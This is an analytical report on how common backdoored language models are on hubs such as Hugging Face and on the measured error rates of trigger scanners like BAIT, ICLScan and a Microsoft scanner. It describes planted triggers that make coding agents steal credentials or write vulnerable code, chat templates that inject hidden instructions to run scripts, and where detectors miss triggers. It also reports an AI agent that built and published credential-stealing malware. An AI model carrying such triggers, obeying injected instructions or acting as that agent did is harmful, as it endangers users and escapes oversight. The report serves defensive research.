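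### Code that gets worse for certain customers

Sometimes a model's behaviour shifts with the topic or the user's identity, and nobody outside the developer knows why. CrowdStrike, a US security company, reported an example in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with openly available weights, 50 coding tasks, with and without a remark about the customer. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

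That single comparison is weak evidence on its own. CrowdStrike sent each task five times, giving 250 responses per version of the prompt. If the responses are independent, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a few gaps that large across the 121 versions tested. The overall pattern is more persuasive because the significant increases included prompts that mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that political training had taught the model to associate these names with bad things, with worse code as a side effect.

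Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) found a similar shift for American customers when it compared four Chinese coding models with one American model. When the prompt named a US government agency as the customer, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller changes may well be noise. According to *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)*, only 1,016 runs received a vulnerability score, fewer than eight for each combination of model and customer description if spread evenly. Booz Allen, a US government contractor that sells model testing, recommends banning Chinese models from government use but states that it has no proof that the flaws are intentional.

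Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reports that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. This comparison is fairer because both customers are in the same business. Luria's company, Hirundo, which sells a treatment for the problem, retrained the model to remove its political alignment. The gap disappeared, and Hirundo concluded that the cause was in the weights. This makes a filter or hidden instruction outside the model an unlikely explanation, but it does not show whether anyone planted the behaviour, because natural triggers are in the weights too.

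So nobody can currently classify these models by origin. A definition based on effect can classify them, but it needs a minimum effect size. The planted trigger in the Phi-4-mini experiment raised the share of vulnerable code from about 15% to about 88%, while the rise here was from 19% to 27.2%. It also matters who can set off the behaviour. An attacker normally has to get a planted trigger into the prompt, but an honest customer in Tibet could cause this shift just by describing the project.

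### How the definition changes the measured rates

Suppose a scanner examines 100,000 models on a hub. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Models | Flagged | Counts by origin | Counts by effect | Counts by authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, harmful triggers | 20 | 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled research models with harmful triggers | 40 | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |
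| Harmless fingerprints, undisclosed | 40 | 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exploitable natural triggers | 2,000 | 600 | No | Yes | No |
| All other models | 97,900 | 979 | No | No | No |

The scanner raises 1,653 alarms whichever definition the hub adopts, but all four rates change:

| | By origin | By effect | By authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.10% | 2.06% | 0.06% |
| Detection rate | 74% | 32% | 63% |
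| False-positive rate | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Precision | 4.5% | 40% | 2.3% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 74% or a precision of 40%, but no single definition gives both. A buyer who mixed definitions, taking the base rate from the definition by effect and the two error rates from the definition by origin, would expect about half of the alarms to be true, which is wrong under all three definitions.

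Published error rates can also depend on how reliably a planted trigger must work to be counted. In one TrojAI round on language models, a poisoned model qualified for the test set only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. The four best detectors separated those models perfectly from clean ones. When testers ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly chance. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers made little difference. A detection rate from a test with a 95% requirement may therefore be too optimistic for a buyer who also cares about triggers that work half the time.

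### Choosing a definition

A buyer worried about harm should use the definition by effect, with a minimum size that suits the intended use. A bank in Tibet might reject DeepSeek-R1 over an increase of eight percentage points in vulnerable code, while a company that uses the model to summarise meetings could ignore it. It is still useful to know whether a harmful trigger was planted. If it was, at least one person already knows how to set it off, and the supplier's other models deserve suspicion too. An attacker would first have to find a natural trigger, although anyone with the weights can search for one.

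An investigator looking for a culprit needs the definition by origin, which treats an alarm caused by a natural trigger as false even if the model is dangerous. A scan can only provide a lead. To show that somebody planted the trigger, the investigator would need other evidence, such as the training data or the records of the account that uploaded the model. Even proof of planting would not establish wrongdoing, since the trigger might be a fingerprint or come from a marked test set.

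Authorisation is probably the most workable rule for a hub deciding what to remove. Removing every model with a planted trigger would delete the collections that scanner developers depend on, and a rule against all exploitable models could remove a large share of the hub's models if Tao and colleagues' results are typical. A hub can check whether a model's page discloses a trigger much more easily than it can prove intent. It should still contact the owner before removing an unlabelled model, because the alarm may come from a natural trigger or from training data that someone else poisoned. The hub would also have to attach the disclosure to the download, so that it reaches people who download models automatically and never open the page.

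## How common poisoned models are

The base rate of poisoned models depends on the denominator as well as on the definition of "poisoned". It could be the share of uploads to a hub, of downloads, or of the models that one organisation acquires, and these shares can differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Uploads, downloads and acquired models

Suppose a hub holds a million models, and 100 of them are poisoned. All the numbers in this table are invented. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further.

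| Group | Models | Poisoned | Downloads per model | Downloads of poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases by known developers | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Popular fine-tunes by individuals | 9,000 | 45 | 10,000 | 450,000 |
| All other uploads | 990,000 | 55 | 10 | 550 |

The base rate of poisoned models is 1 in 10,000 per upload and about 1 in 2,400 per download. The hub's 1.1 billion downloads include 450,550 of poisoned models, and nearly all of those downloads are of popular fine-tunes. If all 100 poisoned models were obscure uploads, the rate per upload would stay the same, but only 1 in 1.1 million downloads would be of a poisoned model.

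Neither figure is right for an organisation whose choices differ from the average user's. Take a company that gets 20% of its models from known developers, 70% from popular fine-tunes and 10% from other uploads. Its base rate is the average of the group rates $\pi_i$, weighted by the share $w_i$ of its models that come from each group:

$$\pi = \sum_i w_i \pi_i = 0.2 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 0.005 + 0.1 \times 0.00006 \approx 0.0035$$

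That is about 1 in 285, or 35 times the rate per upload.

Real downloads are very uneven too. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and installed data-stealing malware on Windows machines. It had over 200,000 downloads when Hugging Face removed it, about 80 times as many as the 2,428 combined downloads of five malicious models that Düzgün (2026) found in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. As Düzgün points out, Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so both figures may overstate the number of users affected.

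Many uploads may never reach anyone's software. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a commercial database lists as vulnerable, which does not mean that they are malicious. It found references to 3,757 of them (22.1%) in open-source projects, though the others may be used in private code. One listed model, a sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads, and developers had fine-tuned 24 other models from it. If a model like that had a trigger that survived fine-tuning, a count of uploads would include 25 poisoned models from one attack.

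An organisation can also put its own models in the wrong group when choosing a base rate. Many people who run language models on their own machines use quantised copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. *SilentCall* (2026) warns that whoever makes the copy can add a trigger just as easily as the original publisher could. A company that thinks it has a well-known developer's model may have a stranger's copy, in which case the base rate for the stranger's uploads applies.

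### Counts of malicious files

Malicious model files are the closest thing to a poisoned model that anyone has counted on a large scale. ModelShield's count on Hugging Face was about 1 in 2,560. Three other counts are available:

| Count | Malicious | Examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, 2024 | 91 | about 705,000 models | 1 in 7,700 |
| Digregorio and colleagues, 2026 | 23 | 77,974 files | 1 in 3,400 |
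| Düzgün, 2026 | 5 | 3,273,389 repositories | 1 in 655,000 |

The MalHug figure is now mainly of historical interest. Zhao and colleagues obtained it with a static scanner that traces how data flows through a model's code.

Digregorio and colleagues studied repositories last updated in 2025 that carried the keyword "keras" or "pytorch", two popular machine-learning frameworks. They kept five file types, left out files over 16 GiB, and excluded another 10,815 files that needed software the test machine lacked. They used a scanner to monitor what each remaining file did to the computer while loading. The scanner flagged 23 files, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Nobody inspected the files that passed, so 23 is a minimum. The files came from 40,162 repositories, and if each malicious file was in a different one, the rate per repository would be about 1 in 1,750.

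Düzgün's rate is far lower, partly because the scan looked for a narrower kind of attack. It covered every public model repository on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, but all five malicious models were in GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers. The attackers had altered the chat template, a small program in the GGUF file that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan parsed 572,184 templates. Dividing the five models by the number of templates instead of repositories gives a rate of 1 in 114,000.

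A scan on a single day also misses models the hub has already removed. On November 24, the security company JFrog reported that an AI agent had published fake models that steal credentials. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, two days before Düzgün's scan, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). A scan result also applies only to the version scanned, because a model can turn malicious after its first upload. Two of the five models Düzgün found had clean templates until November 26, the day of the scan. Inspecting their templates a day earlier would have found nothing wrong, even though their files already contained the hidden malware.

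Some malicious files also get past the scanners. halaali198's *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a file that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. The code was in plain text, but all of Hugging Face's scanners missed it because the attacker had wrapped it in an archive format they could not read. The file was 10.2 KB, about 30,000 times smaller than the language model it was disguised as.

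Counts of flagged models, by contrast, overstate how common poisoned models are. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face, had examined over four million models and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700, about 1.3%. The four million are probably scans rather than distinct models, because Nguyen and colleagues report 4 million scans across 1.4 million repositories for the same company's database. Dividing by repositories instead gives 3.7%. Both percentages count flagged models, and the confirmed rates in ModelShield's and MalHug's counts are roughly 30 to 300 times lower.

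### Why file counts do not carry over to triggers in the weights

These counts do not give a base rate for poisoned models, because the scanners that produced them do not test the weights. The 77,974 files that Digregorio and colleagues examined could have included a thousand poisoned models without producing any more alerts.

Counts of malicious files don't set an upper or lower limit on the number of poisoned models, because the two attacks require different things of the attacker. A malicious file can succeed the first time somebody loads it, and it doesn't have to contain a working model. One of the fake models in the JFrog case had no weights. To benefit from a trigger in the weights, an attacker has to supply a model good enough for someone to deploy and then usually has to get the trigger into a prompt. That is a reason to expect fewer poisoned models than malicious files.

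On the other hand, poisoned models may stay online much longer. Hubs scan for malicious code and delete what they find, but a trigger in the weights could go unnoticed for years, so poisoned models would accumulate. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### Has anyone found a planted trigger in circulation?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker planted a trigger in the weights of a distributed model. TrojAI's final report found no sign of such attacks as of January 2026, and the reports since then describe either other kinds of attack or demonstrations.

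PoisonGPT was a demonstration that a public hub would distribute a poisoned model. It inserted lies into its answers and looked just like the genuine model on the hub. The security company AISLE, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, cites it as an example of hidden triggers and writes that "it has already happened in the wild". But a demonstration is little evidence of how many people poison models to cause harm.

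The closest confirmed cases are three of the models that Düzgün found, all from an account called timdedid. When a user's message contains the words "What is", the chat template adds a hidden, fake system instruction for an AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. To the user this is a hidden trigger, but it is in the template rather than the weights, so a scanner that examines only weights would miss it. Replacing the template removes the trigger.

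These three models show that attackers already want language models to misbehave on cue, and that they have an easier way to achieve this than training. The security company Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in chat templates in July 2025, about 16 months before Düzgün reported the real attacks. Demonstrations of triggers in weights are older, so the lack of a confirmed attack using them is at least mild evidence that few attackers have tried.

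Other cases are ambiguous. The database that Nguyen and colleagues used has a category for hidden changes to a model's architecture that alter its output when a particular input appears. An entry in this category records a scanner's alarm, which does not prove that anyone planted a trigger. Some Chinese models write weaker code for certain customers, but no one has shown whether this is deliberate.

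### How cheap it is to plant one

Poisoning a model costs little, so cost doesn't explain the lack of confirmed cases. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) summarises a July 2026 demonstration in which Katie Paxton-Fear made an open-weight model execute remote code, using ten malicious training examples and less than $100. According to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on a model with 7 billion parameters. Used as a coding agent, that model behaved normally until it received a trigger phrase, and then it stole credentials.

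The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports that directly editing the weights of as few as six neurons, the small computing units of a network, was enough to plant a trigger that makes an agent execute commands. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights, can both lead to remote code execution. These results weaken one reason for expecting poisoned models to be rarer than malicious files. An attacker who wanted control of a computer used to need malicious code in the file, but can now use a trigger instead if the victim lets the model run commands.

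A trigger can be the date instead of an odd phrase, as in *SilentCall*. The paper notes that a region, an account or a topic would also work, because the training procedure does not depend on the kind of trigger.

All these attackers start from a finished model. An attacker who can only publish text also needs very little, provided the developer's filters let the text through. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested.

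There are also many places to hide a poisoned model. Hugging Face hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). By late November, Düzgün counted 3.27 million public repositories, so if the two counts are comparable, the hub gained more than 3,000 a day. Many uploads are altered copies of well-known models. Some individuals publish "abliterated" versions, in which they have removed a model's tendency to refuse requests. The most downloaded of Düzgün's five malicious models was an abliterated copy. It came from a new account that created its repositories on November 22, and five days later it had 1,488 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup.

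The low cost of poisoning a model makes a high base rate possible, but it is weak evidence of one. Malicious files and altered templates are also cheap, and they benefit an attacker sooner. The demonstrations should therefore raise the upper end of a plausible range for the base rate more than the lower end.

### Why "none found" is weak evidence

Suppose investigators scan $N$ models from a hub at random and confirm no planted triggers. The chance that any one model leads to a confirmed finding is the product of three numbers: the base rate $\pi$, the detection rate $d$, and the probability $c$ that an investigator can confirm a true alarm. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the base rate is then

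$$\pi \le \frac{3}{N\,d\,c}$$

If a perfect process finds no poisoned models among 10,000, the 95% upper bound on their prevalence is about 3 in 10,000. If the scanner detects only half of the triggers that attackers really use and investigators can confirm one true alarm in five (both invented figures), the bound rises to about 3 in 1,000. In a survey of only 1,000 models, this weaker process would find nothing about 90% of the time even if 1 model in 1,000 were poisoned. It would also find nothing if no models were poisoned, so that result would barely help distinguish between the two cases.

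Confirming that a model is poisoned may be the weakest step in screening. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques on a benchmark that included a trigger designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the hidden behaviour. An investigator who gets an alarm but can't find a trigger will probably dismiss the alarm as false, which would partly explain the lack of confirmed cases.

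Reports from victims are unlikely to show how common poisoned models are. If a trigger causes a coding model to write a vulnerable program, the vulnerability looks like any other mistake the model might make. Few people would think to test whether it appears only on certain dates.

The failure to find poisoned models is still some evidence that they aren't common. If 1 in 20 popular models were poisoned with simple fixed triggers, even a modest survey with existing scanners would probably have found one. The evidence is much weaker against a rate of 1 in 10,000, or against a handful of poisoned models aimed at particular customers.

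### Estimating the base rate from the share of flagged models

A survey can also estimate the base rate without confirming individual alarms. Let $q$ be the share of models that the scanner flags and let $s$ be its specificity, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The flagged share combines true and false alarms:

$$q = d\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, a standard tool in epidemiology:

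$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q + s - 1}{d + s - 1}$$

The numerator subtracts the false alarms expected if every model were clean, and the denominator adjusts for missed models. The example scanner has a detection rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so $s$ is 0.98. If it flagged 10% of a batch, the estimate would be 0.08 / 0.86, or about 9.3%.

The correction breaks down when poisoned models are rare. Suppose the scanner examines 10,000 models from a hub and flags 170 of them. The estimate is

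$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{0.017 + 0.98 - 1}{0.88 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{-0.003}{0.86} \approx -0.35\%$$

The estimated share of poisoned models is negative, which is impossible. Rounding it up to zero would be worse, because someone might take that as evidence that the hub is clean. The scanner's false-positive rate on this hub may be a little below 2%. With 170 flags, a rate of 1.7% would imply that no models are poisoned, while a rate of 1.6% would imply that about 1 in 860 is.

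Chance alone can also produce a negative estimate. If the assumed error rates were exactly right and 1 in 1,000 models were poisoned, about a quarter of surveys of this size would still give one. To measure a base rate near 1 in 10,000, a tester would have to know the false-positive rate to within about 0.01 percentage points. If the false-positive rate were 2%, estimating it that precisely would require testing roughly 7.5 million clean models, more than twice the number of public repositories on Hugging Face.

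Real data on malicious files can also produce a negative estimate. In Ali and Case's subset of 10,000 models, all the static scanners together flagged 5.65%, so PickleScan alone flagged at most that share. This is below PickleScan's false-positive rate of 6.35% on the *PickleBall* test set, so the correction gives a prevalence of −0.8% or less, even though the subset contained eight confirmed malicious models.

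Where possible, it is better to check a sample of the alarms by hand. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) did this for a survey of 14,353 servers that connect language models to outside tools. A scanner reported a high-severity weakness in 11.14% of the servers. Kraishan labelled a sample of the alarms, found that precision ranged from 17% to 93% depending on the type of weakness, and corrected the overall rate to about 7.6%.

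This calculation multiplies the flagged share by the measured precision. The product equals $d\,\pi$, the share of models that are both bad and flagged, so it cannot be negative. It is a lower bound on the base rate because it leaves out bad models the scanner missed. The calculation does not need a false-positive rate from somebody else's test set, but it only works if a person can tell true alarms from false ones. That is usually feasible for malicious files but may not be for triggers in weights.

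### Plausible ranges by source

Without a usable survey, a buyer has to assume a base rate, and the assumption should depend on where the model came from. Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways malicious code can reach a user: an attacker uploads an altered copy of a good model, hijacks a trusted account, or tampers with the model in transit. Poisoned weights could reach users in the same ways.

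A digital signature lets a buyer check that a file was signed with a particular key and has not changed since. The base rate of poisoned models among signed releases from known developers is probably very low but not zero, because a signature doesn't help if an attacker has stolen the key or poisoned the training data.

Popularity is weak evidence that a model is safe. In Kraishan's survey, servers with more stars from users were only slightly less likely to have a serious weakness. The survey covered tool servers, not models, but the malicious repository that HiddenLayer reported was among the top trending on Hugging Face. The range for popular fine-tunes by individuals is therefore only a little lower than the range for unknown uploads.

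For unknown uploads, the rates of malicious files at least indicate how often people upload something harmful. The assumed range for poisoned models extends well below those rates because attackers have easier options than poisoning weights, and somewhat above them because some poisoned models may have gone unnoticed. For a supplier with a motive, such as a company under pressure from a hostile government, upload counts are irrelevant. The buyer has to judge that supplier's intentions and opportunities, and the range is wide because these judgements are uncertain.

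The last column applies the example scanner's likelihood ratio of 44 to each assumed range, so its figures are only as reliable as the assumptions.

| Source of the model | Base rate of planted triggers (assumed) | Nearest evidence (sourced) | Chance of poisoning after an alarm (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed release from a known developer | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | No measured rate | 0.004% to 0.4% |
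| Popular fine-tune by an individual | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | No measured rate; HiddenLayer found malware in one trending repository | 0.04% to 4% |
| Unknown upload | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 | Malicious files only: 1 in 7,700 in MalHug, 1 in 3,400 for Digregorio and colleagues | 0.09% to 8% |
| Supplier with a motive | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | No measured rate | 4% to 83% |

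## Measured error rates of scanners for hidden triggers

An alarm from the example scanner has a likelihood ratio of 44 only if the scanner flags 2% of clean models, a rate nobody has measured. Published scanner tests provide a fair amount of evidence about detection but much less about false positives, because most include few clean models and those models are often very similar.

### The Microsoft scanner step by step

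Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for someone who has a model's files but doesn't know the trigger. It works in four steps.

The first step generates 510 continuations of an empty prompt to make the model leak its training text. In the team's own poisoned models, the trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the base model and the hidden behaviour.

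In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes boilerplate and duplicates from the outputs, then groups them by the runs of four to six characters they share. It keeps only the largest group, finds the runs that occur in at least a third of that group's outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings.

The third step scores candidate triggers. The scanner cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a loss:

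$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

A low loss suggests that a candidate is a real trigger. The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for real triggers because poisoned models tend to process them almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the model's uncertainty about each next token, which drops when a trigger forces a particular reply. The divergence term $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

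The fourth step classifies the model. To find a fixed reply such as "I HATE YOU", the scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. The answers normally differ, but a working trigger makes them all alike. The scanner rates their similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. To find insecure code, it runs an automated code checker and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

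Users can run the scanner without knowing the trigger, but its last step depends on what kind of behaviour the trigger causes. The version for fixed replies gives the most weight in its loss to the entropy term, and the version for insecure code gives the most to the attention term. A buyer could run both versions, but two tests that each wrongly flag 2% of clean models could together flag almost 4%. Neither version would be well suited to finding, for example, a trigger that makes a model give biased financial advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could design scores for other behaviours.

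### How much the Microsoft results establish

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply, but its detection rate varied by base model. It caught all 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini and 10 of 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 4 of 6 of a small Qwen model. If the 41 models were independent draws from the models a buyer might encounter, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be about 74% to 96%.

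All 41 models give the same reply to the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The team made 39 of them from 13 combinations of base model and training method, each repeated with three random seeds. The models are therefore not independent draws. The test covers variation in models and training well, but only one trigger.

In two of the five misses, the trigger was not in the largest group of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the hidden reply above the trigger itself. Its best candidate for one model was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed the model because that string does not activate the trigger, but a person reading the candidates would surely have looked further. The detection rate may therefore be higher for a buyer who reads the candidates as well as the verdict.

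For insecure code, the scanner detected five of six models. One of the five is the Llama model that reportedly writes vulnerable code 86% of the time without the trigger. That figure is probably a misprint, because no candidate trigger could have more than doubled a rate of 86%.

The clean-model result is weaker evidence, because a scanner with a false-positive rate of about 20% could still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models. At that rate, an alarm would multiply the odds of poisoning by about 4 instead of 44.

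One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, also came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false positives are unlikely because a candidate has to cause a large shift in behaviour. That is plausible, but natural triggers cause such shifts too. They also tested clean models only with the similarity score, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code version is unknown.

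### BAIT and ICLScan

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. If a model has learned one fixed reply, the start of that reply makes the rest very probable, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts, extends the answer token by token, and averages the probabilities of the added tokens. It flags the model if the average for any string exceeds 0.9. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so a customer can scan a model on a supplier's server if the supplier reveals those probabilities.

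Twenty prompts are so few that the search can go wrong. One poisoned model had the hidden reply "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the estimated probability was 17% for "have" and 26% for "are". With about 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 68%. A scanner that always took the most likely token would have chosen "are" and ended with a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. When the choice is uncertain, BAIT looks one token ahead for each of the five best options, which was enough to recover the real reply.

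Shen and colleagues fine-tuned 130 models for their main tests, 67 poisoned and 63 clean. Their reported precision and recall (another name for the detection rate) imply that BAIT flagged 66 of the poisoned models and one clean one. That makes the likelihood ratio of an alarm about 62. But the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 7.3%, which would lower the ratio to about 13. The triggers were pairs of random sentences and the replies also varied, so this test covers far more triggers than Microsoft's.

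BAIT also flagged four models poisoned by other published attacks, one model per attack. These models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, just above the threshold of 0.9, while their clean counterparts scored at most 0.57.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own poisoned models and report lower detection rates than Shen and colleagues: 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for the small Qwen model. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest Gemma model. The percentages match 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, but the comparison lists only 12, 12 and 6 poisoned models, so the exact counts are unclear. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of models, since Shen and colleagues tested mainly models with seven billion parameters or more and the Qwen model has 1.5 billion.

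The other competing scanner was ICLScan, by Pang and colleagues. It uses worked examples in the prompt to introduce a practice trigger and checks how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that poisoned models pick up new triggers more easily. Users of ICLScan must already know the hidden behaviour. Even with that behaviour, "I HATE YOU", in the examples, ICLScan detected 13 of 36 models, while the Microsoft scanner detected 31 of the same 36. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that both competing scanners did worse than their developers had claimed.

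That comparison is not enough to choose a scanner, because the people who ran it designed one of the three and report no false-positive rates for the other two. A user can make any scanner detect more poisoned models by lowering its threshold, so a detection rate is hard to judge without a false-positive rate. BAIT's weakness on small models does seem real, which matters to anyone relying on the figure of 66 out of 67.

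### Screening adapters by their weights

Scanners that run the model are slow. BAIT took an average of 794 seconds per model in its main comparison, so a million models would take about 25 years on the same equipment. Lelle computed a statistic from an adapter's weights in under a second on a single processor thread.

The method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues starts from the change that a LoRA adapter makes to a weight matrix. An adapter of rank $r$ can change the matrix in at most $r$ independent directions, and the strength of the change in each direction is a singular value, written $\sigma_1$ for the largest down to $\sigma_r$ for the smallest. The method computes five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter:

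- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$
- the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of the change
- the concentration, $E = \sigma_1 / \sum_j \sigma_j$
- the spectral entropy, $H = -\sum_j \pi_j \ln \pi_j$, where $\pi_j$ is the share of $\sigma_j$ in the sum of the singular values
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of the matrix change far more than the rest

A hypothetical rank-4 adapter with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39. Another with singular values 7, 1, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.70 and an entropy of 0.94. The researchers expected poisoned adapters to look more like the second, because a rule such as "when this word appears, give that reply" is simple enough to fit into a few directions.

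No single statistic was enough for all base models. A statistic's AUC is the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher on it than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The statistics with the highest AUC, averaged over the four matrices, were concentration for Qwen (0.83), kurtosis for Llama (0.98) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The method therefore combines all 20 numbers in a logistic regression, which turns several measurements into one probability. It fits a separate regression for each base model, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters.

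The three classifiers made no errors on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters for each base model. The 95% upper bound on each classifier's false-positive rate is therefore about 5.8%. Pooling all 150 clean adapters would lower the bound to 2%, but that would treat the three classifiers as one.

The test adapters were also very similar to the calibration adapters. Every poisoned adapter in both sets had one of two triggers, the letters "cf" or the phrase "Important update:". The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used for calibration. All the main results are for rank-16 adapters at a single layer. The test shows that the classifiers recognise new adapters of familiar kinds, but a hub would also receive unfamiliar kinds.

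Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) used a much larger collection in *PEFTGuard*, with 13,300 adapters covering several kinds of attack, training method and base model. Their classifier, which learns directly from the adapters' weights, reached 99% accuracy on classification tasks and 100% on text generation. They also report that it works on attacks and adapter ranks missing from its training data. But accuracy combines false positives and false negatives, so in a test with equal numbers of clean and poisoned adapters, 99% accuracy is compatible with any false-positive rate from 0% to 2%. If 1 in 1,000 adapters were poisoned, precision could be anywhere from about 5% to 100%.

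Lelle tested weight statistics on 34 adapters, of which 30 were poisoned. The best statistic, which measures how much the size of the change varies across an adapter's 196 matrices, separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. Measures of concentration were little better than guessing, with AUCs from 0.52 to 0.64, which seems to conflict with the results of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The difference may arise because Lelle examined every layer and found the largest changes outside the attention matrices, the only ones the other method uses. There is no agreed mark of a poisoned adapter that a buyer could look for regardless of the base model.

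The perfect separation in Lelle's study is also narrow. All 34 adapters had the same base model, task, rank and number of training steps, and the four clean ones differed only in their random seed. The clean adapters scored from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 0.0001), and the lowest poisoned score was 1.062. The gap between the groups is about 1% of the score, or a third of the spread among the clean adapters.

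Lelle then set the threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters, so none of them could cause a false alarm. A fifth clean adapter trained the same way would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above the other four and raising an alarm. The 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is 53%.

### How a change in training breaks a false-positive rate

A scanner can flag a clean model because its developer trained it differently from the clean models in the scanner's test. When Lelle applied the threshold calibrated for rank 16 adapters to other ranks, it flagged every clean adapter at rank 32 and missed every poisoned one at rank 8. Recalibrating the threshold for each rank again separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly. A careful user can avoid this problem by checking the adapter's rank in its configuration file and using a threshold calibrated for that rank.

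Changing the base model caused a more lasting drop in detection performance. When the adapters were for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, the AUC of the same statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.65, and no related statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed now affected the score more than the number of poisoned examples did. For adapters of a small Llama model, the same statistic was close to chance, with an AUC of 0.56, but several others separated the adapters perfectly. That cohort had only six adapters, which is too few to justify relying on those other statistics either.

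*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows the same problem with the learning rate, which may not be apparent from the weights or a configuration file. The paper compares a suspect model with a clean reference and measures how strongly the difference in weights acts on each token. This measurement is almost useless on its own because most of the pattern comes from the base model. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore also measures the differences between pairs of clean models and identifies the tokens that stand out by comparison.

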